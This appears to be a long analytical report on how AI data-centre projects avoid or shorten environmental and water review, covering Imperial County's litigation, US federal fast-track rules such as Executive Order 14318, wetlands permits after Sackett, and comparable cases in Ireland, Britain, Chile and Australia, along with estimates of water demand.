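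On 22 April, two weeks after the merger vote, the company asked for river water from the Imperial Irrigation District, the public utility that holds the valley's rights to the Colorado River. The district refused on 1 May under a rule that bars new connections for small parcels close to a city's drinking-water supply. It told the company to apply instead to the city of Imperial, which was suing to stop the project. The company sued the district on 5 June. It argues that the rule does not cover untreated water for industrial cooling, and that the district has granted water to only two industrial projects in 16 years.

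News reports differ on how much water the suit seeks. KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* gives 260 million gallons a year, but also gives about 880 acre-feet, which is about 287 million gallons. TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing* (2026) also gives 287 million.

| Figure | Million gallons a year | Acre-feet a year | Average gallons a day |
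|---|---|---|---|
| Company's application to the district | 287 | 880 | 786,000 |
| Developer's stated need | 274 | 840 | 750,000 |
| Volume in the first news reports | 260 | 798 | 712,000 |

The 287 million figure is the application's 880 acre-feet converted to gallons, so it is the one to use. The lower number may be a rounding or an earlier estimate. The gap is under a tenth and matters less than the lack of a peak-day figure, since all three numbers are averages.

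The data centre would take about 0.03% of the district's yearly entitlement of 3.1 million acre-feet. The company offers to offset this by leaving 160 acres of leased farmland unplanted, which it says would free the same volume. This is a reasonable argument for the river, provided the land stays unirrigated for as long as the data centre runs. The offset would do less for the Salton Sea, because the lake depends mainly on water draining off irrigated fields and a cooling system evaporates most of the water it takes.

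If the computers drew all 330 megawatts around the clock, the stated need of 750,000 gallons a day would be about 0.36 litres withdrawn for each kilowatt-hour. That is low for a site with cooling towers in one of the hottest valleys in the country, and would make more sense for a design that evaporates water only in hot weather. The computers would probably draw less than the full 330 megawatts, which would raise the ratio somewhat. An environmental report would have to show the calculation.

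The exemption removed another safeguard. California requires a water supply assessment for very large projects, including any that would use as much water as 500 homes. The assessment compares supply with demand over 20 years, including runs of dry years. At one to two households per acre-foot, the data centre would use as much water as at least 880 homes. But the requirement applies only to projects subject to CEQA, so a county that classes a project as ministerial does not have to request an assessment.

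A dry-year analysis would matter here. In August 2026 inewsource (2026), a local investigative newsroom, reported that an appeal court had ruled against the county over the review of a separate project. The judges found that the review had not adequately addressed possible mandatory cuts in Colorado River supplies.

### Imperial County: the ruling and the objections

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, followed the city with its own lawsuit in May 2026. Its lawyer, Kathryn Pettit, told KPBS that the county was breaking the project into small pieces to avoid review (*Sierra Club sues Imperial County over approval of massive data center complex*, 2026). Judge Brooks Anderholt heard the case on 29 July, issued a tentative decision for the challengers on 31 August and confirmed the result on 9 September.

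Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling from local and legal press reports: "Before classifying individual permits, the agency must identify the CEQA project." The county instead classified the grading first, then the merger, and never got to the data centre. The judge found that the record supported a "fair argument" that the whole project might cause significant effects, which is the low bar California law sets for requiring a full environmental impact report. The ruling does not ban the data centre, but the Sierra Club's local director and a lawyer for the city both said it would in effect force the county to start again.

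The developer's case against the decision is stronger than the headlines suggest. Rucci set it out on 1 September in Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision*. His main point concerns the grading rules, on which the rest of the decision depends. They allow the county engineer to issue a permit if four conditions on farmland, drainage, the water table and the steepness of slopes are met. None of these conditions lets the engineer require a data centre to be smaller or quieter, or to use less water. Rucci argues that an environmental report would serve no purpose if the county could not have acted on it.

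The judge set aside the merger as part of the larger project without finding that the county had any power to refuse it. Rucci argues that the rule against splitting a project determines whether CEQA applies, but that CEQA gives an agency no new powers, so the county cannot withhold an approval that other laws require it to give. He also objects that the judge ordered a full report without letting the county do an initial study first, and relied on a design with 132 gas generators after the company had cut the number to 20.

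The Sierra Club and City of Imperial replied that the county's code leaves room for judgment, since the engineer may refuse a permit, attach conditions or refer the matter to the supervisors. They said the findings did not depend on the number of generators, and that the company offered the reduction only after they sued and could withdraw it at any time. That last point also matters for water, because a public review is how a county turns a promise about design into a condition it can enforce.

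An appeal court could accept Rucci's argument about grading, because it is odd for a review of cooling water to depend on a permit for moving earth. But the county's conduct counts against him. Its commissioners asked for workshops, its supervisors held a contested vote, and its planners described that vote as discretionary. Rucci answers, correctly, that officials cannot create discretion by exceeding their powers, but his argument would mean that every supervisor was legally required to vote yes.

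After the ruling, Rucci told KPBS that he would ask for a new trial and appeal if the judge refused. He also said he was looking at other sites with no homes nearby.

### Imperial County: the freeze

While the case was under way, the supervisors voted unanimously to stop approving data centres for 45 days. The vote came on 16 June, ten weeks after they approved the merger, as KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026) reported. In July they extended the freeze by ten and a half months. Rucci sued over that as well and won.

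California lets a county impose an emergency freeze only if it finds a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. In the Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026) of 21 August, Judge Jeffrey Jones found that the county had not identified such a threat. Its ordinances referred to "concerns regarding adverse effects" and to possible conflict with rules the county had not yet written. The judge accepted that permits were imminent, and said that if the county had stated facts showing how those permits would cause harm, he would not have questioned their truth.

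Within three weeks, Judge Jones found that county officials had identified no threat from data centres, and Judge Anderholt found enough evidence of possible harm to order a full review. The decisions are compatible because Jones looked only at what the county had written into its ordinances, while Anderholt looked at the whole record for one project. But skipping assessment had a drawback in Jones's court that the county probably did not foresee. Its lawyer said there that the freeze was meant to find out what the harms were. If the county had already studied the project, it would have had specific findings to put in the ordinance.

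The county said on 28 August that it respected the ruling. By 22 September it was drafting a new freeze to meet the court's concerns, according to Dodd's *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (2026). Rucci's project is unlikely to be the last in the county to cause this kind of dispute. inewsource's *Imperial County approves data center moratorium* (2026) reported that other developers had proposed data centres on industrial land there and also claimed that state review did not apply.

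### When phases count as one project

Judge Anderholt's ruling concerned several permits for one building. Companies often build data centres in phases over a decade or more, which makes the problem harder because total water demand may end up several times that of the first phase, as in Botetourt County, Virginia.

In a 1988 case about a university laboratory in San Francisco, California's Supreme Court held that an environmental review must cover later expansion if it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first phase and would probably change the project's scope or its environmental effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied a similar principle in 1999, when it ruled against Ireland over size thresholds that let developers avoid assessment by dividing up peat extraction and other projects. It held that splitting a project must not defeat the purpose of the EU directive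 on environmental assessment.

The best-known case in which the splitting argument failed against a data centre is also Irish. Apple published a masterplan for a campus of up to eight data halls near Athenry, County Galway. It sought permission for only the first hall and supporting works, with an environmental assessment of that phase, and the national planning board approved it in 2016. Two local objectors, Sinéad Fitzpatrick and Allan Daly, argued that the board should have assessed the whole masterplan, but the High Court rejected this in 2017 and the Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in 2019.

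The Supreme Court reasoned that the duty to assess applies to the development for which a company seeks consent. The board had to take account of the masterplan as far as practically possible at that stage, and it had done so. Each later hall would need its own permission and assessment. Apple had already abandoned the project in 2018, blaming the delay.

The two outcomes are fairly consistent. In Athenry the first phase had an assessment, and the law guaranteed one for every later phase. In Imperial County the pieces were steps towards a single building, and the county's method would have left all of them unassessed. A campus like Apple's can still cause water problems, because by the time planners assess the eighth hall, the company will have built seven and the utility will have laid pipes for them. Planners can realistically consider whether the source can support the whole campus only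 when they assess phase one.

### Screening and promised mitigation

In Britain and the European Union, the usual way to avoid a full environmental assessment is a negative screening decision, which can take into account the design features the developer promises. This is sensible, because a full study of a harm that the design already prevents would be wasteful. But it is hard to decide how certain a promised measure has to be to count.

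In the English case *Gillespie v First Secretary of State* (2003), a minister had decided that housing on a contaminated gasworks needed no environmental assessment because the developer would clean up the land. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because nobody yet knew how complex the clean-up would be or whether it would work. When deciding at screening whether a project needs assessment, an authority can rely on ordinary, well-tested measures, but it cannot assume that uncertain ones will succeed. For a data centre, an undertaking to install dry coolers is closer to an ordinary measure, but a plan to use recycled water is uncertain if the city has not agreed to sell any.

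Ministers made a mistake of this sort at Iver, a village in Buckinghamshire where the council had refused permission for a large data centre. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, overruled the council and granted consent without an environmental impact assessment. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, took the government to court. The government then admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the decision. It had treated the developer's mitigation measures as a reason not to require an assessment, without making sure that the developer would have to carry them out.

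The conceded error appears to have been mainly about energy and the resulting carbon emissions. The campaigners' wider complaint included water, but the Iver case is weak evidence that officials misjudged the local water supply. It is much better evidence about the procedure, because the same problem could arise with any promise made at screening, including one about cooling.

In April 2026 the developer accepted binding commitments. A planning authority can enforce these, unlike a description of good intentions, so they supply what the original decision lacked. They do not replace an environmental assessment, which would have let the public comment before the decision.

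A developer can keep its planning permission even after a successful challenge to the screening. In *Champion v North Norfolk District Council* (2015), the UK Supreme Court found that a council had wrongly relied on unproven measures to protect a river from a grain store's runoff. The court let the permission stand because the measures had since satisfied the expert bodies and a full assessment would probably have made no difference. Developers therefore have some reason to proceed after a doubtful screening, since they may later be able to show that the harm did not arise.

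### Consent first and water later

Authorities sometimes leave water out of an environmental assessment, or treat it vaguely, and rely on conditions to be settled after consent. Some deferral is unavoidable, because a developer rarely knows exactly which coolers it will use when it applies. California law permits deferral if the agency commits to reducing the harm and sets a measurable standard that the later design must meet, but it forbids approving a project first and studying its effects afterwards. In *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988), a county had allowed a small sewage plant on condition that the owner later commission a study of its effects on soil and groundwater. The court held that the study had to come before approval.

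The state's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to water supply in 2007, in a case about a new town near Sacramento. It held that an environmental report must identify the likely long-term water sources and the effects of using them, and that a city may not avoid this work by promising to halt construction if the water does not arrive. Hawk's reassurance in Imperial County that the developer would still have to find water rested on much the same promise. He could offer it only because the county had classed the project as exempt.

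New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, assesses large data centres as projects of state significance and requires developers to submit an environmental impact statement, but these statements can contain little detail about water use. A 2025 Reuters review found that the state had approved all ten data-centre applications it had decided since 2021, although they lacked measurable plans to cut water use. Together they could use up to 9.6 billion litres a year, nearly 2% of Sydney's maximum supply. State rules asked developers to show how they would minimise water use but set no figure, so a general description was enough to comply.

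The finding means that a regulator could not later tell whether a site had met its commitments. With little effort, the state could have written a condition that capped litres used on the hottest day or set a maximum WUE. The finding does not show that any of the ten should have been refused, and 2% is not a crisis for a city of that size.

An assessment can also come so early that it describes the wrong project. In Pine Island, Minnesota, the city had studied the area where Ryan Companies proposed to build a data centre for Google. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy sued in October 2025, arguing that the study lacked specifics on the data centre. FOX 9's *Pine Island Google data center construction halted by court* reported that a judge blocked construction on 22 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, after finding that the group was likely to succeed. The order was interim,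 not a final judgment on the study.

In 2020, Google won environmental approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, with cooling that would draw on the city's aquifer. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the approval because the authorities had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, after years of campaigning by residents against the water use, Google announced that it would restart the approval process with air cooling. Like Amazon in Stafford County, Virginia, Google changed its engineering after an authority pressed it on water use.

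### The case for approving without an assessment

Some approvals without an assessment are legitimate. Requiring a full study of every small project would draw attention away from the few that matter, and a negative screening is lawful where the likely effects are minor. A data centre with sealed loops and dry coolers may not need an assessment for its water use, as long as the consent stops the owner from adding evaporative cooling later. Its electricity use, noise and generators could still justify one.

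By-right zoning lets a landowner build any use on a published list without special permission. It is meant to let companies buy land knowing what they may build there, and to stop officials from favouring one applicant or yielding to a crowd. Housing campaigners in California want more of it because opponents of new homes have often used CEQA lawsuits to delay them. In Imperial County, the company's representatives point out that the same zoning allows 225 other uses, some of them heavier than a data centre, and that no one demanded a study of those. On this view, neighbours who object to a use should ask the county to change the list for everybody.

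By-right zoning moves the environmental judgment to the time when the county lists its permitted uses, so the defence depends on what the county knew then and how good its judgment was. Imperial County added data centres to its list in 2017. In his tentative decision, Judge Anderholt observed that the public notices had described the changes as minor, that the initial study had a single page on land use, and that staff had not analysed data centres separately. The planning director told the supervisors that staff had compared data centres with other permitted uses at the time, but the county could not find the documents. Rucci replies that the missing documents do not prove that nobody did the work, and the judge agreed that it was too late to challenge the ordinance itself.

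Even a careful study in 2017 could hardly have covered a 330-megawatt AI complex. A county could keep most of the certainty its list gives developers by allowing data centres by right only up to a stated peak-day water demand and requiring a permit above it. They would know the rule in advance, and those who chose dry cooling could stay under the limit.

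## Fast-track rules written for AI data centres

The shortcuts in Imperial County came from zoning and permit rules not written for AI. Since 2025, several governments have also made rules specifically to speed up data centres, citing the importance of AI. The United States has gone furthest, although the change that removed most public notice there came from a court case about a family's building plot in Idaho.

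### Executive Order 14318

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It commits the government to rapid construction of AI data centres and their power supply "by easing Federal regulatory burdens". An executive order directs how federal agencies use their existing powers, so it cannot rewrite a statute or overrule a city council.

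The order covers any facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity supply for AI. A project qualifies for faster treatment if it meets one of four tests: its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. An AI data centre covered by the order almost automatically meets the second test, so the $500 million test matters more for the power lines, gas turbines and chip factories that the order also covers.

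Under the order, a bigger data centre gets a quicker review, though in environmental law a bigger project is usually more likely to need a full study. None of the order's four tests concerns water.

Several provisions deal with NEPA, the federal law on environmental review. An agency can list a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect as a "categorical exclusion" and skip the NEPA study for it. Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that could help qualifying projects, and told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to work with them on new ones. An exclusion applies to the federal action, such as granting a lease or a right of way, and is not a finding that the data centre itself is harmless.

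The order also tells the Commerce Department to set up financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. This support is unlikely to trigger an environmental review. If federal assistance is less than half of a project's total cost, agencies must presume that the government lacks substantial control over the project, and NEPA does not apply without that control. A $10 billion campus could in principle receive $4.9 billion in federal loans without the loans triggering a review.

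Congress had already exempted assistance over which an agency lacks sufficient control, but it set no percentage. The 50% line is the president's reading of the statute, and a court might not accept it. The line makes some sense because a lender with no say over the design could do little with an environmental study. But a government that lends $4.9 billion can ask for a say, for example by making dry cooling a condition of the loan. The presumption lets it skip the study that would help it decide whether to do so.

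Other provisions allow a single consultation on endangered species to cover ten years of common construction work, open federal land to data centres, and direct the EPA to find contaminated industrial sites that developers could reuse. According to the law firm Williams Mullen, the EPA has been developing criteria for choosing these sites, not naming particular properties. Building on old industrial land spares farmland and wetlands, so this part of the order may help the environment if the sites are cleaned up properly.

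These changes have little direct effect on water supply, because most data centres were already not subject to NEPA review. The order matters more because of what it led the Army Corps of Engineers to do about wetlands.

### The stated reasons

Trump's order describes the technologies it promotes as "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published the same day, argues that AI needs far more electricity than the country now generates, and that China has been expanding its grid quickly while American capacity has stagnated. It also argues that environmental permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build the infrastructure "with the speed that is required".

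The plan went further than the order on wetlands. It recommended looking into a new nationwide data-centre permit that would need no advance notice to the Corps and cover sites as large as a modern AI campus. The order asked the Army only to decide, within 180 days, whether a dedicated permit was needed.

The urgency predates both documents. Trump's order revoked one that President Joe Biden had signed six months earlier, which also aimed to get AI data centres built quickly on federal land, but with conditions about clean power. These are the reasons governments give, and the officials who approve a particular site may have others.

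### Deadlines in public

FAST-41 is a federal programme, created by a 2015 transport law, that coordinates the permits for large projects and publishes a timetable for them. Trump ordered the Permitting Council, which runs the programme, to include data centres. The first to join was a fifth building on the Richmond, Virginia, campus of QTS, the company whose unmetered connections went unbilled in Fayette County.

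A much larger project followed in June 2026, SB Energy's planned 10-gigawatt data-centre complex in southern Ohio, which includes new gas generation. The Permitting Council said the project would strengthen American leadership in the "global AI technology race". According to the Federal Permitting Dashboard, the site covers about 1,300 acres of private land beside the Energy Department's Portsmouth complex. The dashboard lists two of four federal review processes as complete, with the rest expected by 29 January 2027, about seven months after the project joined.

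This is the easiest of the American fast tracks to defend, because it cancels no study and lets residents see which agency is deciding what, and by when, though a published deadline does put pressure on staff who find a problem late. The timetable covers only federal permits, so residents will still have to look elsewhere for information about cooling water.

### What a wetlands permit decides

The most important fast track concerns the section 404 permit, which covers the filling of streams and wetlands, not the use of drinking water. A data centre that skips this permit also skips public notice and a review of one kind of harm, the loss of wetlands and the flood storage, filtering and habitat they provide.

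Individual permits are a partial exception, because the Corps must weigh a long list of public interests before granting one, including water supply. If a resident raised water supply in a comment, the Corps would have to consider it but could give it little weight. The builder must also show that no practicable alternative would do less damage. Few data centres need to be near water, and for projects that don't, the Corps presumes that a less damaging alternative exists unless the builder proves otherwise.

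Many builders now avoid all this. The table sets out the three positions a data centre site can be in.

| | Individual permit | Nationwide Permit 39 | Outside federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The project would destroy more than half an acre of protected streams or wetlands | Half an acre or less | The Clean Water Act does not protect the streams or wetlands that the builder would fill |
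| What the builder does | Applies, and shows that no less damaging alternative is practicable | Notifies the Corps, and can usually start after 45 days if it hears nothing | Nothing at federal level |
| Public notice of the project | Yes | No | No |

### The *Sackett* ruling

The last column grew a great deal in May 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *Sackett v. EPA*. Michael and Chantell Sackett had started filling a plot near Priest Lake, Idaho, to build a house, and the EPA told them it contained protected wetlands. All nine justices sided with the couple, and five adopted a much narrower test for all wetlands. Federal law now protects a wetland only if it has a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water, so that it is hard to tell where one ends and the other begins. Before the ruling, a wetland could qualify if it significantly affected a river downstream,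 even with dry land in between.

The US Army Corps of Engineers still decides, site by site, which waters federal law protects. Its *Pre-2015 Regulatory Regime Approved Jurisdictional Determination in Light of Sackett v. EPA* (2026) covers about 1,008 acres in Clark County, Arkansas, though nothing in it identifies the land as a data-centre site. The Corps found that federal law protects about 36 acres of forested wetland there. It found no protection for about 7 acres of isolated wetland and open water, or for nearly five miles of channels that carry water only after rain, so an owner could fill those without telling the Corps.

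Gerber (2026), in *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits*, attributes the five exemptions to the same ruling. In 2025 the EPA told its field staff to read the ruling even more narrowly. Developers of a site of more than 600 acres for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in rural Milam County, Texas, had already requested a permit. They withdrew the request after the new guidance because they had concluded that federal law no longer covered the site's wetlands. Willson (2026) reported the case in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, using public records obtained by POLITICO, and a project spokesperson confirmed that the project needed no permit.

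Milam County is unusually good evidence because paperwork from before and after the guidance shows that the same developers, on the same land, first thought they needed a permit and then decided they did not. In most places nobody can make that comparison because the developer never applied.

### Nationwide Permit 39

A builder whose site contains protected wetlands may still avoid an individual permit. The Clean Water Act lets the Corps issue nationwide permits, each lasting up to five years, for classes of activity that do minimal harm, both individually and combined. The public can comment when the Corps drafts a nationwide permit, but not on the projects that later use it.

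Nationwide Permit 39 covers commercial developments such as shops, restaurants and business parks. When the Corps reissued it in January 2026, within the 180 days that Trump had allowed, it added data centres to the list by name. It kept the half-acre limit and the duty to notify the Corps before starting, and so stopped well short of what the AI Action Plan had recommended. Data centres are commercial developments, so builders could already use the permit for them, and the new wording mainly removes doubt about that.

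The half-acre limit has weakened since 2023 because it counts only the streams and wetlands that federal law still protects. A developer could fill all 7 unprotected acres of the Clark County land, plus half an acre of the protected forest, and still qualify for the permit.

The limit also applies to each "single and complete" project. Builders may not split one project to stay under it, but a phase that they would build even without the others can count as a separate project. This suits campuses built one building at a time. A Corps official decides, without a hearing, whether eight halls are one project or eight, the same question Irish judges faced at Athenry.

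### How many data centres use these routes

POLITICO reviewed 95 Army Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. Willson reports that at least 26 data centres were being built in streams and wetlands under streamlined permits, and that dozens more, in states including Texas, Utah and West Virginia, had no wetlands permit.

These are minimum figures, because the law now covers so little water in dry states that some developers may never contact the Corps, and their sites would not appear in a search of documents. The count could also overstate the damage, since it doesn't show how many acres the 26 projects filled. Some may have chosen their layouts to stay under the limit, as the limit is meant to encourage. Amazon told Willson that it tries to choose sites that avoid streams and wetlands.

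One of the 26 is an Amazon-backed data centre on the outskirts of Canton, Ohio. The Corps issued the only federal permit it needed in August 2025. Krista Meredith, a nurse practitioner who has lived in the area for two decades, learned of the project the following winter, when construction equipment was already on the site. "You should allow everyone to have a voice," she said. Hundreds of people signed a petition against the project.

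Meredith was worried about water and air quality. A wetlands hearing would not have been the usual place to settle either concern, but she would have learned from it that the project existed. Sara Gonzalez-Rothi, a law professor and former Biden administration water official, said part of the permit's purpose is "letting the public know that this activity is planned for this place". Residents can lose that notice even where the wetland is minor.

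The timing of the Canton approval also suggests that rules written for AI were not the main reason the project could use a streamlined route. The Corps approved it a month after Trump's order, which had not yet changed any wetlands permit, and five months before the Corps named data centres in Nationwide Permit 39. The route was open mainly because of a general ruling that applies equally to housing estates and pipelines.

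Projects that fill a lot of protected wetland still go through the long process. Landers's *OpenAI data center would fill 72 acres of wetlands* (2026) reports that OpenAI needs permission to alter 72 acres of wetlands for its campus in Effingham County, Georgia. That is 144 times the nationwide limit. Without waiting for the permit decision, county commissioners scheduled their vote on the site plan, which shows six data-centre buildings, for 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026) reported that residents questioned both the timing and the wetlands permit.

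A full review can still end in approval. In Scioto County, Ohio, the state environmental agency held a public hearing on 6 May 2026 about 23.91 acres of wetland on a site for Google, and issued the permit on 10 June despite opposition. The Columbus Free Press, a campaigning outlet that opposed the decision, reports that $3.9 million in payments for replacement wetlands elsewhere in the watershed went through the same day.

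### AVAIO in Arkansas

Federal policy has pushed forward a project near Little Rock while questions about its wetlands remain unresolved. AVAIO Digital Partners, a Connecticut company, announced the project in January 2026. Axios' *Arkansas lands $6B data center deal* (2026) puts the cost at $6 billion for the first phase and up to $21 billion in total, on 760 acres of unincorporated Pulaski County. The company has contracted for 150 megawatts of power, according to News From The States, and could take one gigawatt. The first phase exceeds the executive order's $500 million threshold, and also its 100-megawatt threshold if AI uses most of the power.

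Federal law protects Fish Creek, which runs along the eastern edge of the site. Construction could affect some of the streams and wetlands that feed the creek. *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center* (Cline, 2026) reported in late November that their legal status remains uncertain while the federal rules change. Cline found that the shift in wetlands policy had already sped up the project.

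AVAIO has sued Pulaski County over the county's rules for data centres. Moore (2026), in *Data center developer sues Pulaski County as permit questions mount*, adds that the project has no wetlands permit. The company may not need one if the Corps finds that the feeder streams fall outside federal law. The county, whose rules AVAIO is challenging, would then be one of the few public bodies left with a say over the site.

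The Corps' attitude to applicants matters more when so much is left to interpretation. In spring 2026 it was reviewing a separate Google data centre in Arkansas and had asked for public comment. Jay Townsend said the focus was on "helping the applicant get to 'yes'" while making sure that the proposal complied with the law, according to Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026). This is weak evidence of special treatment for AI, though critics could take it as proof of bias. The Corps has long described its job as protecting waters while allowing reasonable development, and permit offices in many fields help applicants fix their plans.

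### Ohio's abandoned discharge permit

In late 2025 Ohio's environmental agency drafted a general permit for wastewater and stormwater from data centres. A data centre that discharges to a river normally needs its own permit, with limits that suit that river and a chance for the public to comment. Under the draft, operators could instead have filed a notice to be covered by a single set of terms written by the state.

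The draft stated that some lowering of water quality was necessary for important social and economic development. That wording alarmed people, but it is close to the standard test in American water law for letting a clean river become somewhat dirtier. The bigger weakness was that the agency would have made a single judgment for all the state's rivers before knowing which data centres would discharge where. Cooling-tower blowdown that a large river can dilute may be too salty for a small stream at low summer flow.

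Ohio has since dropped the plan, Thorsberg (2026) reported on 22 July in *Ohio Scraps Controversial Plan to Ease Data Center Wastewater Discharges*. Each data centre there must get its own permit to discharge to rivers or send its wastewater to a sewage works that will take it. The episode suggests that opponents have a better chance when a proposal deals with data centres alone. The public comments on a general permit once, at the start. Ohio's draft was a separate document about one industry, whereas Nationwide Permit 39 went out for comment among dozens of other federal permits, with data centres added in a few words in a list.

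### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain has tried to speed up data-centre development mainly by choosing places for it. In January 2025 the government announced AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get better access to electricity and help with planning. By January 2026 it had named five: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

A developer inside a zone still has to apply for planning permission, and the authority still has to screen the project for environmental assessment where the rules require it. Zone status also doesn't reserve any water, which matters at Culham because the Environment Agency classes the region as seriously water-stressed. Naming a zone gives the government a chance to study the water supply for the whole area before the first application arrives, a study that phased campuses usually lack. It also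 creates an expectation that projects will be approved, so a planner who later finds a shortage will have to disappoint ministers as well as a developer.

A second change, in force since January 2026, lets the developer of a large data centre in England ask for it to be treated as a nationally significant infrastructure project, so that a minister decides the application instead of the local council. At Iver, ministers had to overrule a council to get the same result. The rules on environmental assessment still apply on the national route, so it does not by itself remove any study of water. But in December 2025 Parliament passed a law removing the statutory duty on developers of such projects to consult local people before applying. Residents can still take part once the application is in, when the cooling design is harder to change.

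### The European Union's proposals

In April 2025 the European Commission set a target of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It planned a law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, that would simplify permits for projects that meet standards on resource efficiency, a condition the American order lacks. Whether that condition would protect a town's water supply depends on how officials measure efficiency, because a standard based on annual WUE would reward sites that use nearly all their water on the hottest days.

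In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate regulation to speed up environmental assessments in general, with deadlines for authorities and quicker procedures for strategic projects, including digital ones. It will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it. The proposal would shorten assessments, whereas the American changes mostly remove the need for one. A short assessment can still be good if the developer supplies the right figures at the start. Otherwise, a firm deadline makes it harder for the authority to hold the project until the figures arrive, as Wilmington's planners did.

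## Data-centre water demand compared with other industrial users

How much a skipped assessment matters depends partly on how much water data centres use. Supporters and critics often quote figures that are correct but measure different things, such as withdrawal versus consumption, or annual use versus use on one hot day.

### National totals

Most public figures for data-centre water use in the United States come from the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024). It estimated that data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion. The team, at the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, based its estimates on equipment shipments and simulated cooling systems rather than water meters. The Congressional Research Service puts on-site use in 2014 at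 5.6 billion gallons, so on-site use roughly tripled between 2014 and 2023.

Han and colleagues reached a similar answer from company disclosures for 2024. They estimate that data centres withdrew 68 to 79 million gallons a day, or 25 to 29 billion gallons that year. If three-quarters of that evaporated, consumption was about 19 to 22 billion gallons. The disclosures cover most of the computing that the largest technology companies run, but only about a fifth of that in centres that rent space to others. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* gives the current range as 17 to 19 billion gallons.

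The laboratory has since updated its electricity estimates, but its latest water estimate is still the one for 2023. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and forecast that they will use 649 in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843.

These totals cover every kind of data centre, including those that run websites, bank records and video streaming. Nobody has measured AI's share of the water. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that AI servers used about 40 of the 176 terawatt-hours of electricity that data centres drew in 2023, a little under a quarter. But *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, Ren's 2026 testimony to Vermont's legislature, attributes the expected rise in electricity demand almost entirely to AI.

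AI's share of the water could be higher or lower than its share of the electricity. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, cites a modelled WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour for AI sites, against a national average of 0.36 in 2023. The two figures cannot both be right for 2023. If AI had used 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour on nearly a quarter of the load, the average would have exceeded 0.36 even if every other data centre had used no water. Liquid-cooled AI racks also need evaporative cooling on fewer days, which could lower AI's share.

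### Water used to generate the electricity

The 211 billion gallons is much less certain than the on-site figure, mainly because of hydropower. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity rather than to irrigation, flood control or boating. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) finds that the US figure for hydropower can range from about 4 to 84 litres per kilowatt-hour depending on this choice.

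ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, argues in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) that the estimate may be too high. The estimate implies more than twice as much water per unit of electricity as the US Geological Survey (USGS) found for power stations that run on steam. At the USGS rate, the 211 billion would fall to roughly 85 billion. But the USGS rate leaves out hydropower, which makes little sense for data centres in the Pacific Northwest. On either figure, power generation consumes several times as much water as on-site cooling.

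Some forecasts are not comparable with these estimates. Facilities Dive reported a projection by Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors, that indirect use could rise by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030. That is about 20 to 36 times the whole 2023 estimate, so the projection probably includes the water that power stations withdraw, most of which they return.

Dry cooling still saves water when the water used by power stations is counted. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) combines on-site and power-station water consumption for each kilowatt-hour a site draws. On gas power, the total is about 1.2 litres for a site with air-cooled chillers and 3.1 litres for one with water-cooled chillers. The air-cooled site would consume more water overall only if it used more than two and a half times as much electricity,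 and real differences in electricity use are far smaller.

### Projections for 2030

Han and colleagues project that US data centres will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons of water a year by 2030 and consume 60 to 110 billion, if they need as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024. The withdrawals would be 0.6 to 1.1% of what public water systems withdraw, but the consumption would be 4 to 7% of what those systems' customers consume. The second share is larger because data centres evaporate much more of the water they take than other customers do.

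In Han and colleagues' optimistic scenario, water use per kilowatt-hour falls by 10% a year. Withdrawals would then be about 43 to 78 billion gallons, or 0.3 to 0.6% of the public total, and consumption 2 to 4%. The low end of each range assumes slow growth in computing and the high end fast growth. In Smith and colleagues' central forecast, electricity use grows by about 22% a year. This is nearer the top of the 13 to 27% that Han and colleagues used as a guide, so the upper half of each water range is more likely.

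Other published assumptions would give very different results. Masanet reviewed 31 studies and combined their highest and lowest inputs for the United States in 2030. The highest total, including water used for power generation, was about 24 times the lowest. On-site consumption alone ranged from 66 billion to 1.5 trillion litres (about 17 to 400 billion gallons). The low end equals the 2023 estimate, so better cooling could in principle offset all the growth.

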